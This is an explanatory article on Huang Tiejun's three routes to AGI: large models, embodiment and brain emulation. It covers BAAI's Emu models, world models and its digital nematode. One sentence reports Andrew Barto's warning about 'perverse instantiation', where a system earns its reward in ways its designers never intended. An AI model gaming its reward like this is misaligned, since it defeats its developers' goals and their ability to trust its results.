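# Huang Tiejun's three technical routes to AGI: large models, embodiment and brain emulation

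## Who Huang Tiejun is and what his three routes are

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) is a computer scientist at Peking University and the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院), a non-profit research institute founded in 2018. Since about 2023 he has described three technical routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he usually means AI that can do the wide range of tasks people can. The first is the large model, a very large neural network that learns from huge amounts of recorded data, as the language models behind chatbots do. The second is embodied AI, in which a system with a real or simulated body learns by acting and observing the results. The third is brain emulation, which copies the structure and dynamics of a nervous system into a machine closely enough that the machine does what the nervous system does.

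### Huang and BAAI

Huang has a professional stake in each route. He directs Peking University's Center for Large Model, which covers language and vision models as well as "embodied large models", according to the university's *Centers for Artificial General Intelligence*. His research group at the university is the Brain-inspired Lab. 活动家's *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017), the transcript of a Beijing conference panel that May, lists him, then head of the university's computer science department, among the speakers on whether big data and deep learning would lead to general AI or researchers should look elsewhere.

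According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, BAAI was one of the first organisations in China to develop large language models, through its Wudao series. Huang was BAAI's president before he became its chairman. His successor as president, Wang Zhongyuan, reported on the institute's year at the BAAI Conference in June 2024. Synced (2024) lists the report's headings as language models, multimodal models, embodied intelligence and biological computing, so the institute was already working on all three of Huang's routes.

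In a May 2025 interview summarised by the Peking University Brain-inspired Lab (2025), Huang described BAAI's task as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do". He explained why in a 2026 interview with The Intellectual, a Chinese science outlet (published in English as Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*). He said that a professor may need a year to raise the money for a complete system, by which time the field may have moved on, and that companies prefer to wait until somebody else has shown that a path works. An institute with this role has a strong reason to keep pursuing unproven routes, so Huang is partly making the case for BAAI when he argues for several routes.

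### What supplies the intelligence

That interview is one of two texts from 2026 that show how Huang divides the field. The other is his closing talk at a forum on AI and neuroscience during the June 2026 BAAI Conference, which the news site Huanqiu (环球网) summarises in Chinese in *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026). Neither text discusses the 2023 version of the scheme, so they don't show how he first worded it or ranked the routes.

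Both texts rest on two principles from biology. The first is that structure determines function, since DNA fixes an animal's body and brain, and these fix what it can do. The second is that function shapes structure. The environment moulds bodies, DNA and brains over evolutionary time, and experience trains the connections between neurons after birth. Huang said in the June talk that in today's AI, the Transformer (the neural network design behind most language models) serves as the inborn structure, and training on data serves as experience. A builder who wants more intelligence can therefore seek it through data, an environment or a better structure, which correspond to the three routes.

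**A large model gets its intelligence from recorded data.** Engineers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to predict each next token from the ones before it. Training changes the network's internal parameters after a wrong prediction and strengthens the connections that produced a right one. *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙” 我科学家为人工智能打造“通用大脑* quotes Huang comparing this to the game of continuing a song lyric. Older methods gave a word much the same numerical representation wherever it occurred, whereas a Transformer takes context into account by computing how any two tokens in a sequence relate to each other. Huang illustrates this with the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, whose clues are scattered across dozens of chapters. OpenAI's GPT series is the standard example of this route. Huang grants that such a system has no senses and can learn what symbols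 mean only from their relations to other symbols.

**An embodied system gets its intelligence from interaction.** It acts, the environment changes, and the system adjusts to the result, often by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward signal. A standard example is DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. Huang gave reporters a more physical example in June 2026 (智东西, *70分钟深度对话黄铁军*, 2026). Two small table-tennis robots can play each other without human help and generate data for the price of electricity. Once they are much better than amateurs, they can go to sports halls and schools as practice partners and learn from their opponents. He compared the older approach to learning from books, which hold static knowledge. A person who wants to grow also needs to perceive the world, act in it and revise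 their ideas from the feedback.

**Brain emulation reduces the need for learning by copying a nervous system that has already evolved.** The builder maps the neurons and their connections (a connectome), models how each neuron responds to its inputs, then runs the model and compares its behaviour with the animal's. The usual starting point is the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, and BAAI has built a digital version. Some learning is still needed, as BAAI's worm uses reinforcement learning to produce its movements.

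Huang's June 2026 talk went through BAAI's projects in turn. The labels in the right-hand column below follow the definitions just given and are not Huang's own.

| Project | What it does | Where its intelligence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Emu | Turns language, images, video and actions into tokens and predicts the next one | Recorded data |
| "Objective world" model (in development) | Predicts the next physical state instead of the next token | Recorded data, with physical measurements added |
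| Brainμ 1.0 | Turns brain signals from humans, macaques and mice into tokens for a single model | Recorded data |
| BAAI Worm | Simulates a nematode's nervous system and body | Evolved structure, plus reinforcement learning |
| BAAI Heart | Models a human heart, with training on electrocardiograms, CT scans and diagnoses | Evolved structure and recorded data |
| OpenComplex | Models biological molecules | Not a route by itself; it supplies the molecular layer of biological simulation |

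Brainμ is a large model, though it is the entry most likely to be mistaken for brain emulation because its subject is the brain. It learns from recordings of brain activity the way a language model learns from text, and it does not copy any animal's wiring.

### Three hard cases

Most current chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning as well as on text. Developers have the model produce many answers to, say, a mathematics problem, reward the ones a checker accepts and adjust the model to make such answers likelier. This trial and error is typical of the embodied route, yet nobody would call a chatbot embodied. Huang distinguishes the two by physical interaction. He told reporters in June 2026 that a purely digital model works from prompts and faces no physical consequences for its mistakes, while an embodied one has to see, hear, touch and exert force. That criterion keeps the chatbot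 on the large-model route, but it also excludes DQN from the embodied route, because DQN's Atari screen is just as digital as a mathematics checker. If simulated worlds count, then a language model that learns by operating a computer arguably counts too. It seems better to treat the difference as one of degree, based on how much of a system's skill came from records that others left behind and how much came from the consequences of its own actions.

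A robot run by a large model raises the opposite problem, because it has a body but may not be on the embodied route. Many companies control robots with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in images and instructions and outputs movements. Huang thinks this is reasonable for defined jobs such as carrying and grasping. He describes a VLA as three models joined together, and contrasts it with a world model, a single model that perceives, predicts how its surroundings will change and acts on the prediction. The distinction isn't strict, since BAAI turned its own single-network model, Emu3, into a VLA. The definitions of the routes depend more on how a robot is trained than on how its model is designed. A robot that learned from recorded demonstrations, and whose parameters stay fixed while it works, is still on the large-model route. It moves onto the embodied route as its own actions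 start to provide its training data.

Huang's plans for collecting data make this distinction even less clear. He considers remote-controlled robots too expensive a source of data and would rather have people wear smart glasses and earphones that record what they see and hear as they work. He presents this as a move from offline data to live, interactive data, but for the robot it is still a recording of someone else's interaction.

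The spiking neural network is easier to classify. Its artificial neurons signal in brief pulses, as biological neurons do, while those in an ordinary network pass along continuous numbers. If engineers chose the wiring and training set the strengths of the connections, little else besides the way of signalling comes from evolution. The network is then brain-inspired AI and belongs to whichever route its training came from. The Chinese word 类脑 ("brain-like") can cover both inspiration and emulation, which makes the two easy to confuse. Some of Huang's own work is brain-inspired. The spike camera he described in June 2026, which is meant to feed a world model, borrows a principle from the primate retina. It measures light pixel by pixel and requires computation only where the light changes.

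### How he ranked the routes

Before 2023 Huang emphasized the brain. In 2015 he argued that machines could match the human brain by approximating it physically or virtually. He also co-wrote *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (刘, 张 and colleagues, 2021), a seven-author paper on the security risks of AGI. The paper called the neurocomputer, a machine that carries its signals in spikes, one of the basic routes to AGI. By Logogram's reading, it also treats whole-brain emulation as the only way to reproduce the human system of values in a machine, though a hard one. These statements show that he expected the deepest results to come from work on the brain, though they don't amount to a ranking of the three routes.

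By 2026 Huang no longer ranked the routes the same way for speed and for ultimate promise. He puts large models first for speed because he thinks they already work, and he now calls next-token prediction the only universal path for all kinds of data. Embodied AI is behind them, and he told 智东西 that a general world model for robots is still at an early stage. On ultimate promise, he said in the June talk that AI's long-run development has to return to "structure determines function" and find neural and bodily structures more powerful and more efficient than the Transformer. This is a weaker commitment than the one in the 2021 paper, because a better structure might come from copying a brain or from an engineer who borrows one good idea from it.

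### Older divisions, and other paths in China

Huang's scheme divides AI differently from an older classification. *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward third-generation AI"; 张, 朱 and 苏, 2020) describes two paradigms that have competed since the field began in 1956. Symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and symbols, led until the 1980s. Connectionist AI, which uses networks of simple units that learn, rose from the 1990s. Other accounts add a behaviourist school, in which intelligence grows out of action and feedback. 耿's lecture slides, *人工智能的昨天、今天、明天* (2026), place DQN and the Go program AlphaGo in this school.

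Embodied AI clearly continues the behaviourist tradition. Connectionism does not match any single route, because large models, most modern robots and emulated brains are all networks of some kind. Symbolic AI has no route. Huang assigns knowledge bases and expert systems to the period before 2018, when designers controlled every piece of a system's logic. 张 and colleagues would object to confining them to the past, because they argue that neither symbolic AI nor connectionism alone can reach real human intelligence and that AI has to combine the two. Such a hybrid would fit badly into Huang's scheme, since part of its intelligence would come from the people who wrote its rules.

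Huang's interest in several routes at once is not unusual in China. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that China funds both large language models and alternative paths to general AI, including brain-inspired ones. Their companion study, *China's Embodied AI*, describes a nationwide move toward embodiment, supported by policy, and contrasts this with the United States and Europe, where many scientists and the major companies see language models and their multimodal variants as the most promising path. This national pattern fits Huang's scheme, but it isn't evidence that he caused it. Yuan (2025) reports in *Song-Chun Zhu* that Zhu, another Chinese AI researcher, also wants several paths, but for a different reason. Zhu thinks China should break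 with the American focus on models that need a lot of data and computing power, whereas Huang has spent years building such models.

### Two senses of AGI

Huang distinguished two senses of "AGI" in the 2026 interview with The Intellectual. In the looser sense, it is a system that can perform a wide variety of tasks as humans do, and he believes that this already exists. In the stricter sense, the system must also be self-aware. He traces this sense to the term's origin in the late 1990s, and says that nobody has achieved it, or that the question is at least open. The 2021 paper uses 强人工智能, literally "strong AI", for AGI. The more common term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or merely "general-purpose AI", as the English translator of Yuan points out.

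He bases the looser claim on behaviour, arguing that large models can pass for human in conversation and are more capable than many people. He tells critics that a system can be generally intelligent before anyone understands how it works, just as the Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was mature. This is a good answer to the objection about understanding, but a weaker one to the objection that large models can't do enough of what humans do. Hannas and colleagues define general AI as the point at which computers reach or exceed human skill at most or all tasks. Their definition doesn't require self-awareness, but it still sets a higher bar than Huang's looser sense. Many human tasks are physical, and in June 2026 Huang himself said that robots able to match an ordinary person's everyday work were two or three years away.

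## How Huang joins the large-model and embodied routes

Large models and embodied AI developed with different mathematical objectives, but in 2026 Huang argued for treating them as one project. He bases this on his view that next-token prediction, the method by which large models learn, can also teach a machine to see and act.

### Two training objectives

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these step by step gives the probability of a whole sequence:

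P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the training text contains "The cup fell" and each word is one token. The model gives "The" a probability of 0.2 as an opening word, "cup" 0.1 after "The", and "fell" 0.5 after "The cup". The probability of the sentence is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01.

Training reduces the log loss (also called cross-entropy), which adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

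Loss = −ln P(x₁) − ln P(x₂ | x₁) − ln P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

In the example, the total loss is 1.609 + 2.303 + 0.693 = 4.605. The training program calculates how each network parameter affected the loss and shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the total. If these shifts raise the probability of "fell" to 0.8, its loss drops from 0.693 to 0.223. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so raising the probability of "fell" lowers those of "broke" and "sang". The text supplies the correct next token at every position, and the model's guesses don't change the text.

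Reinforcement learning has neither of these conveniences. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is just a number. The aim is to find a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected discounted reward as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is an average over possible outcomes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 for grasping a cup two steps from now counts as 8.1. Nobody tells the robot which movement was correct, and its own choices determine what it sees next, so a robot that keeps knocking the cup over will gather very little data about grasping.

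Developers now combine the two objectives. *Emu3.5* (Emu3.5 Team, 2025) describes a BAAI model that learned first by next-token prediction and then by reinforcement learning. Its average reward rose from about 4.5 to more than 7.1 on a ten-point scale. Programs assigned the rewards by scoring such things as a picture's appearance and its match to the instructions, so the model still had no physical environment to act in. The reinforcement-learning pioneer Andrew Barto warned BAAI's June 2026 conference about a risk of using rewards, "perverse instantiation" (translated), in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers never wanted (智东西, *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界*, 2026).

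### The argument from prediction

In the interview that Geopolitechs translated, Huang starts from the claim that every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future. An animal uses experience to decide whether to flee, and a person uses historical data to judge where the economy is going. On this view, evolution is a long process of raising the probability of a good choice.

His next premise is that any kind of data can become tokens. Emu3.5 converts images with a program called a tokenizer, which divides a picture into squares 16 pixels wide and replaces each square with one of 131,072 codes, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. Engineers can encode a robot's movements in a similar way. The formulas above then apply equally to words, parts of images and robot movements. Since the method has already worked for language, Huang concludes that it can cover images,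 video and action too. He called this a belief that BAAI still had to test with real data.

The premise about intelligence leaves out choice. A perfect forecaster who knows that a cup will fall if pushed still needs a reason to push it or leave it alone. In reinforcement learning, the reward supplies that reason. For a model that predicts the next token of recorded robot movements, the reason comes from whatever the people who made the recordings were trying to do.

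The premise about tokens is true, but turning an image into tokens discards information. A 16-by-16-pixel square in full colour takes up 6,144 bits, while one of 131,072 codes takes up 17. Much of what is lost is repetition, because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike, and the software that turns codes back into pictures can fill in plausible detail. That is fine for an illustration but less useful to a robot that needs to know exactly where the edge of the table is.

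### Build first, explain later

Nobody can fully explain why next-token prediction produces such capable systems, and some critics think this disqualifies them as general intelligence. Huang calls that "a typical bookish mindset" in Geopolitechs' translation. His example is Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said that the Chinese company DeepSeek's model showed no new scientific progress. Huang answers that natural scientists study things that already exist, whereas somebody has to build an AI system before anyone can look for its laws. His comparison with the Wright brothers makes the same point. He said that if people had to finish the theory first, they might not build AI even in 300 years.

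He considers theory unnecessary as a precondition, but not useless. He described this as a change of mind: "I used to think that way myself, but eventually I liberated myself from it."

The argument is a good defence of building without a theory, but it gives little help in deciding what to build. Someone who wanted to copy a brain without understanding it could also cite the Wright brothers. But the brothers had a clear test, since everyone could see whether the machine left the ground. Generality has no such test, and Huang told the interviewer that any finite measurement gives only a small window onto intelligence. A good theory would predict where a system will fail. Builders without one have to find out by testing, so Huang's position makes test results more important.

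### What Emu3 and Emu3.5 showed

BAAI's main test of Huang's belief is Emu3, a 2024 model. *Nature* published the paper on it, "Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models", in early 2026. Emu3 is a single Transformer that handles text, images and video as tokens and learns only by predicting the next one. Its competitors are specialised systems. To generate pictures and video, most developers use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image is left. To recognise what is in a picture, many attach a separate image encoder to a language model. According to Geopolitechs, Emu3 performed comparably to the best specialised systems in both kinds of task. Parity would be enough to support Huang's argument, because he is defending the method's breadth.

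BAAI also tested Emu3's robot-control version, a VLA, on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm has to carry out five instructions in a row. Huang said that it did as well as models designed specifically for robots. *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model* introduced a related model, UniVLA, whose backbone is based on Emu3, as *UniviewVLA* (2026) confirms. UniVLA set new records on CALVIN and other simulated benchmarks. In a comparison in *Unified Diffusion VLA* (2025), a version of UniVLA that could not see earlier frames completed the first instruction 94.8% of the time and all five 69.0% of the time, for an average of 4.26 instructions.

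These are strong results for a method that came from language, but this version of CALVIN includes the test environment in its training data, so a high score is weak evidence about performance in unfamiliar places. *Unified Diffusion VLA* also reports a robot model that works out a future image and an action together by diffusion, and it beat UniVLA. Diffusion therefore clearly works for more than "the relatively narrow domain of image generation", for which Huang considers it suitable. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion, however, because UniVLA predicted future frames only during training, while the diffusion model also generated them when acting.

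Emu3.5 followed in October 2025 and is much larger, with 34.1 billion parameters. It was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, most of them from some 63 million internet videos, or roughly 790 years of footage, which the team turned into still frames interleaved with transcripts of the speech. The training objective was still the log loss, but each visual token counted half as much as a text token so that images would not dominate the training. Throughout training, the loss kept falling on nine sets of held-out examples, some unlike the training data. The finished model matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at making and editing images, and an automated judge rated its output better on tasks that mix images with text.

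Huang goes further, saying that with scale the model begins to understand "spatiotemporal relationships and causal logic", and that scaling laws therefore apply beyond language. The falling loss supports him on scaling, but the evidence on causality is thinner, partly because of how the team sampled the videos. They kept an average of 0.27 frames per second, about one every four seconds, and a cup takes roughly 0.4 seconds to fall off a table. The sampled frames would usually show a cup on the table and then pieces on the floor, without the fall. On robot tasks, Emu3.5 generates a list of steps and a picture of the scene after each one, which is useful for planning but still far from controlling a robot's hand.

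The way BAAI built Emu3.5 also complicates the idea of a single universal method. The team started from Qwen3, an existing language model, so part of Emu3.5's ability came from text. Emu3.5 learned by next-token prediction, but generating images this way was slow. The team then used a form of diffusion to make the finished model refine all the tokens of an image in parallel, which made image generation about 20 times faster with no loss of quality.

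### Why robots need more

Huang wants a general robot to have a world model, which he describes as a single model, whereas a VLA is three models joined together. It seems more useful to distinguish them by what they learn. A VLA learns P(action | images, instruction), so when someone asks it to move a glass away from the edge of a table, it produces the kind of movement that people made in similar recordings. A world model learns P(next state | current state, action), so a robot with one can compare what would happen with a firm grip and a loose one before it moves. The number of parts doesn't determine which probability a system learns, since a single network could be trained to learn just the first and a system made of several parts could learn both.

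Recent work supports Huang on the value of learning consequences. *UniWAM* (UniWAM Team, 2026) found that training on actions alone gives a VLA only a limited grasp of how the world changes. The team's system combines a physical reasoner, a generator of future scenes and an action predictor. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) tested the idea more directly by training one model both to predict video and to choose actions. The model chose actions substantially better when its video training included the true actions than when the researchers hid those actions or added noise to them.

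UniWAM learned largely from recordings of people and robots, and its performance improved steadily as the team added more recordings. Huang nevertheless told 智东西 that static datasets won't be enough. The reinforcement-learning objective suggests why he may be right. A recording contains only the actions somebody took, so it can't show what a firmer grip would have done. A small mistake can also put the robot in a position no human demonstrator was ever in, and it then has no example to follow. A robot that acts for itself collects this missing data. Huang also wants data from smart glasses and earphones, as well as recordings from disabled people who use brain-computer interfaces, which he rates very highly. For now, BAAI's joint laboratory with the robot company Galbot (银河通用) collects data in the ordinary way, using the robot itself in particular settings.

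BAAI is also changing what its models predict. In June 2026 it announced Physis-v0.1, a world model then still in training, which is meant to predict the next physical state instead of the next token. 雷峰网's *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026) sets out BAAI's reasons for thinking that existing world models fall short:

| Type of model | Example | BAAI's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on language | VLAs | Learns the world as language describes it, without the physical consequences |
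| Centred on pixels | Sora, Seedance | Learns the world as pixels describe it |
| Centred on 3D structure | World Labs' Marble | Reconstructing a space is different from understanding it |
| Centred on visual features | Yann LeCun's JEPA models | Changes in the features are not the same as physical laws |

This is a large step away from next-token prediction. Log loss works because the data contain the next token, so the model's guess can be checked against it. Nobody has a recording of the complete physical state of a kitchen, including the weight of every pan and the friction of every surface. BAAI plans to have the model compress text, images and video into a shared numerical representation of that state. Huang also wants to train on scientific measurements, because ordinary data rarely show whether a wall is concrete or wood. The change is consistent with his premise that intelligence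 infers the future from the past, but it seems to weaken his claim that next-token prediction is the only universal path, since BAAI now expects to need a different target for the physical world.

### Objections from Zhu, Wang and others

A sharp criticism of learning from video comes from BAAI's own president, Wang Zhongyuan, who said in June 2026 that video generators are not world models, as 郭添 (2026) reports in *智源大会最清醒的一句话*. His example was a video of pigs flying alongside an aeroplane, which a generator can make because it has learned from science-fiction films without learning the law of gravity. The same worry applies to Emu3.5, whose training videos include games and animation. The log loss rewards a match with the footage whether or not the footage obeys physics, although a good predictor may learn to tell a cartoon from factory footage and apply the right rules to each.

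Wang thinks the whole field needs at least several more years, and he admits that BAAI's own approach is not yet fully proven. BAAI is preparing a test based on household tasks, such as opening fridges and microwaves that work in different ways, and knowing that a metal bowl shouldn't go in the microwave.

Zhu Songchun rejects more of Huang's argument. In *朱松纯两万字演讲*, a lecture that The Intellectual published in July 2026, he called the language model a statistical pattern-matching tool that lacks real understanding, reasoning and knowledge of causes (translated). He said the idea that scale alone will produce AGI was a misjudgement that companies had packaged to attract investment. Zhu believes that intelligence comes from an internal system of values that drives an agent to explore, whereas a large model passively fits outside data. He has long called his alternative "small data, big task",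 meaning that a machine should learn to do many things from few examples, as people and animals do.

Huang responds to the charge of pattern-matching by arguing that accurate prediction requires more than counting frequencies. To predict the next token of a long novel, a model has to build a compressed structure of how the novel's characters and events relate. Results from 2026 favour him, as large models have contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Such progress is hard to describe as fluent talk without reasoning. But today's leading models also learn by reinforcement, so their success is better evidence for large models than for prediction alone.

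Zhu's argument about data is stronger. A child learns that cups fall without watching 790 years of video. Huang could answer from his biological principles that evolution has already shaped the child's brain, so the small amount of data adds to a very large inheritance. That answer is reasonable, but it means accepting that a better starting structure might replace a great deal of training data. Zhu's point about values also identifies the gap in Huang's first premise, because prediction alone doesn't give an agent anything to want.

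*Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*, an article in the magazine of the China Computer Federation (CCCF), discusses whether current machine learning can produce AGI and concludes that the main goal should be trustworthy, usable AI with clear boundaries. It recommends developing general AI in data centres alongside specialised AI. Huang could accept much of this, since he already thinks companies are right to use specialised robot models, but he would disagree about what a research institute should aim for.

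### How general are today's models?

If large models are already general in Huang's looser sense, they should reliably do things that almost anyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that gets one right also gets the others right. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%.

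Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Other tests point to the same weakness, however. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to failing to infer something the picture implied but didn't show, and only 5% to abstract reasoning.

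*HumanSightBench* (2026) gives examples of errors by leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When asked to copy a misspelled word from an image, a model may correct the spelling instead. The examples don't show how common this is, but one would expect this kind of mistake from a system that has learned what usually comes next and relies on that more than on the picture.

Huang could answer that many multimodal systems attach vision to a language model, and that this is the patchwork he objects to. His theory predicts that a model trained on words and images together from the start would make fewer such mistakes. To test this, researchers would need to compare such a model with a patchwork model of the same size and training budget on questions like the one about the mugs. Emu3.5 would be an imperfect candidate because it also began as a language model.

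## Brain emulation: copying the structure of a nervous system

Brain emulation is the oldest of Huang's three routes. It is appealing because a copied nervous system should already have abilities that a large model has to learn from data.

### The argument for copying the brain

Huang made an early version of the case in a 2015 article on the "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. According to Logogram, he named four things that would push machines past people: the replication of the brain's functions, the growing supply of data for machine learning, electronic parts that outperform living tissue, and the ability of machines to run without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve themselves. Machine learning from growing amounts of data is essentially the large-model route, so even his early case didn't depend only on copying the brain.

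Huang, Yu and Liu (2019), in *Brain-Like Machine*, gave the technical case in more detail. Together the two texts supply an argument with four premises:

1. The brain is a physical system. Huang and his co-authors call it a structure of finite complexity.
2. Its structure produces its functions, including intelligence.
3. Scientists can measure that structure and engineers can rebuild it. The 2019 review sees no insurmountable technical barrier to working out how neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) process signals.
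4. Electronic parts run faster than cells. BrainScaleS, a German machine that imitates neurons with electronic circuits, runs about 10,000 times faster than biology.

If all four are true, a machine with the brain's structure should do what the brain does, only faster.

The difficulty is how much detail "structure" includes. If it includes every molecule, the second premise is almost certainly true, but nobody can measure a brain in that much detail. A map of which neurons connect to which is feasible to measure, but it may not be enough to determine what the brain does. The argument therefore needs a level of detail fine enough to make the second premise true and coarse enough to make the third true. Huang and his co-authors bet that the level of neurons and synapses meets both requirements.

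### Copying before understanding

Huang thought engineers could copy a brain before anyone understood it. In the 2019 review, he and his co-authors wrote that people who insist on understanding intelligence first make building it depend on a harder problem. They proposed copying the brain's structure, training the copy until it functions like a brain, and only then trying to understand intelligence. A working machine would help scientists explain the brain.

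They pointed to deep learning, which worked well although nobody could fully explain it. Huang had also used the first aeroplane as an example in 2017. He now defends large models by arguing that people should build first and explain later, an argument he had already used for brain emulation. He has said he once believed theory had to come first, and these texts show he had given up that belief by 2017, years before ChatGPT.

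The argument suits emulation better than large models in one respect, because the brain is a working example to copy and large models have no such example, but it suits emulation less well when something goes wrong. If a copied brain stays silent, or all its neurons fire at once as in a seizure, its builders have to find the faulty part among billions, which is hard without some theory of what the parts are for.

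A later review that Huang co-wrote seems to put understanding the brain first. In *Brain-inspired artificial intelligence research*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024) write that after fully studying and understanding the brain's intelligence, "we may know what intelligence should be provided to machines". Huang was one of eleven authors, so the sentence may not reflect his own view.

### How to build an emulation

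To map the wiring of a nervous system, researchers usually cut preserved tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. The resulting map is called a connectome.

**Modelling the neurons.** A connectome doesn't show how a neuron responds to its inputs, so the builder needs an equation for that. One of the simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

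τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R × I(t)

Here u is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, u_rest is its resting value, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how fast the voltage leaks back to rest. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a brief pulse, or spike, and its voltage resets.

Suppose the resting voltage is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −50 and τ is 20 milliseconds. A steady input worth 15 millivolts (R × I) can only raise the voltage to −55, so the neuron never fires. Doubling the input to 30 millivolts pushes the voltage towards −40, and it crosses the threshold after about 22 milliseconds. If the voltage then resets to −70, the neuron fires about 45 times a second.

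The more realistic Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how the electrical currents through the membrane produce the spike, but they take far more computation.

Each synapse in the model needs a strength, a sign that sets whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, and a rule for how its strength changes. In 1998 the neuroscientists Bi Guoqiang and Poo Mu-ming described one such rule. The connection from one neuron to another gets stronger if the first repeatedly fires just before the second, and weaker if it repeatedly fires just after.

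**Adding a body and an environment.** A nervous system's signals move the body, and that movement changes the sensory input the nervous system receives. If an emulation had no body, its builder would have to invent this input.

An emulation's neural activity and behaviour should both match those of the animal it copies, preferably in situations that the builder didn't use to tune the model. A good check is to disable the same neuron in both and compare the results.

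Ordinary computers are poorly suited to running such a model because they separate memory from processing, and a neuron may send each spike to thousands of others. Huang and his co-authors describe how SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester with more than a million small processors, deals with this. Each simulated spike carries only the address of the neuron that sent it, and routers look up that address and copy the message towards every destination. In theory, the machine could run one to ten billion simple neurons at the speed of a living brain.

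### BAAI's digital worm

The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of its wiring in 1986. BAAI's simulation of the worm, BAAIWorm, appeared in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024. It included 136 of the 302 neurons, mostly those involved in sensing and movement.

The team gave each neuron a realistic shape and divided it into compartments, each with its own voltage. They used electrical recordings of real neurons to set the properties of the simulated ones. They then tuned the connections until the activity of different neurons rose and fell together much as it does in living worms. The simulated nervous system controls the muscles of a soft body in a three-dimensional fluid. When the team placed an attractant such as food in the fluid, the worm moved towards it in a zigzag, as real worms do.

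In his June 2026 talk, Huang presented the worm as a small-scale example of "structure determines function". But if the worm needed reinforcement learning to move, as 环球网's report of the talk indicates, the result shows only that a network with roughly this wiring can move like a worm, not that the wiring makes it do so. The team altered parts of the model to see how its activity and behaviour changed, but a stricter test would be to scramble the wiring, repeat the training and see whether the worm moved any worse.

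Matching the recorded activity doesn't show that a model's connection strengths are correct either, because many combinations of strengths can make the neurons' activity rise and fall together in the same pattern. Worms also lay eggs, sleep and learn to avoid harmful bacteria, and matching their movement towards food is little evidence that a model would reproduce these behaviours.

### From 302 neurons to 86 billion

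| Nervous system | Neurons | Multiple of the worm | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | 1 | Nearly complete, 1986 |
| Adult fruit fly (brain) | 139,255 | About 460 | Whole brain, 2024 |
| Mouse (brain) | About 100 million | About 330,000 | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 2025 |
| Human (brain) | About 86 billion | About 285 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex, 2024 |

The figure for the mouse comes from an essay in Huanqiu, written around 2021 by a president of Zhejiang University. Other estimates are nearer 70 million neurons. By the essay's count, the largest brain-like computers already had hundreds of millions of neurons, enough to match a mouse, but they lacked a mouse's wiring.

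Mapping the brain's wiring has been slow. The 2019 review mentions MICrONS, an American programme that began in 2016 and aimed to reverse-engineer one cubic millimetre of cortex. The programme's main results came out in April 2025. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times that volume, and a human brain is more than a million times that volume. Faster microscopes and better tracing software will help, but Huang and his co-authors expected a detailed human map within about 20 years, which looks optimistic.

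Computing power is also an obstacle to emulating a human brain. The review estimates that doing so in real time, even with the simple neuron model above, would take about 100 supercomputers like Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine that was once the world's fastest. The fastest machines of 2025 were nearly 20 times as fast on the standard benchmark, which would reduce the number to five or six. But that comparison counts only arithmetic, and according to the review, communication between neurons is the more serious obstacle.

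### What BAAI's spike camera and Brainμ are for

The spike camera is brain-inspired rather than an emulation, but it came out of detailed modelling of the fovea, the part of the primate retina with the sharpest vision. Each pixel collects light until it reaches a threshold and then sends a pulse, so brighter points pulse more often. A primate's retinal cells send at most a few dozen pulses a second on average, while the chip can send 40,000, enough to read lettering on a fast-spinning blade. Software can also use the timing of the pulses to reconstruct the picture at any moment.

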